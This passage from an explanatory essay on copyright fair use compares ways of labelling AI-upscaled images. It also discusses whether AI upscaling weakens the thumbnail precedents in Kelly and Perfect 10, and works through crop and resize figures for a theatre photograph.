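| Site-drawn label | Yes, if the site fixes its size on the screen | Little, because the file stays small and unchanged | Lost when somebody saves or frames the picture |
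| Reprinted label | Yes, if the capitals are at least 5% of the picture's height | Might make the copy a slightly worse substitute | Covers part of the picture, and the host has to alter the file again |

A caption is the best choice for a Wikipedia article. Wikipedia's Manual of Style requires one for AI upscales, and it advises against putting text inside images because that makes them harder to use in other languages. For a site that shows pictures in feeds or search results, a label drawn over the thumbnail would work better. Reprinting the label inside the image makes most sense when the host expects people to pass the file on, but encouraging them to do so would conflict with a claim to be making limited use of someone else's photograph.

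A host might argue that a law requiring a readable label entitles it to keep a larger copy. *Warhol* leaves some room for this argument, because copying can be justified if it is reasonably necessary for a new purpose. But the host would have to explain why a caption or a label drawn by the site wasn't enough, and the EU's Code of Practice accepts an overlay. No reported case appears to decide this.

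For an article about upscaling, cropping would work better than shrinking. At 387 by 258 pixels, the carved faces turn back into smudges, so readers can't see the fault the article describes. A 300-by-300 crop of the entrance, taken from the upscaled file at full size, has 90,000 pixels and shows about 6% of the picture. The faces stay visible, and 12-pixel capitals in a label printed on the crop would be 10 pixels tall in the 250-pixel copy. The crop also leaves out most of the photographer's composition, which helps a fair use claim because less of the work is copied and the crop is a poor substitute for the whole photograph.

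### Whether AI upscaling weakens the thumbnail cases

The theatre example also raises a problem for thumbnails that nobody has upscaled yet. In 2003 the Ninth Circuit could assume that enlarging a thumbnail would produce a blurry picture. Today an AI upscaler can turn a 250-pixel thumbnail into a sharp picture 1,000 pixels wide. The details may be wrong, but someone decorating a website may not mind.

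Under *Kelly*, courts should consider what would happen to the market if the defendant's conduct became widespread. If thousands of people upscaled search thumbnails instead of buying licences, photographers could argue that small copies are no longer harmless. A search engine with its own "enlarge with AI" button would be especially vulnerable to this argument, because it would itself be supplying the substitute for a licensed copy.

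Ordinary search thumbnails have two good defences. In *Perfect 10*, the Ninth Circuit gave little weight to the possibility of people saving thumbnails to their phones, because there was no evidence that anybody had. A court would probably want similar evidence about upscaling. The Ninth Circuit also gave more weight to the search engine's different purpose than to the size of its pictures, and AI upscaling doesn't change that purpose.

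Websites that use small copies to illustrate articles have a weaker fair use argument, because their purpose is often closer to the photographer's and they depend more on the copy being a poor substitute for the original. Courts don't seem to have ruled on whether AI upscalers change the market factor. If they decide that upscalers do, a cautious host might halve the width and height of its non-free pictures. The theatre photograph would then be about 194 by 129 pixels, and any label printed in it would also be half as tall.
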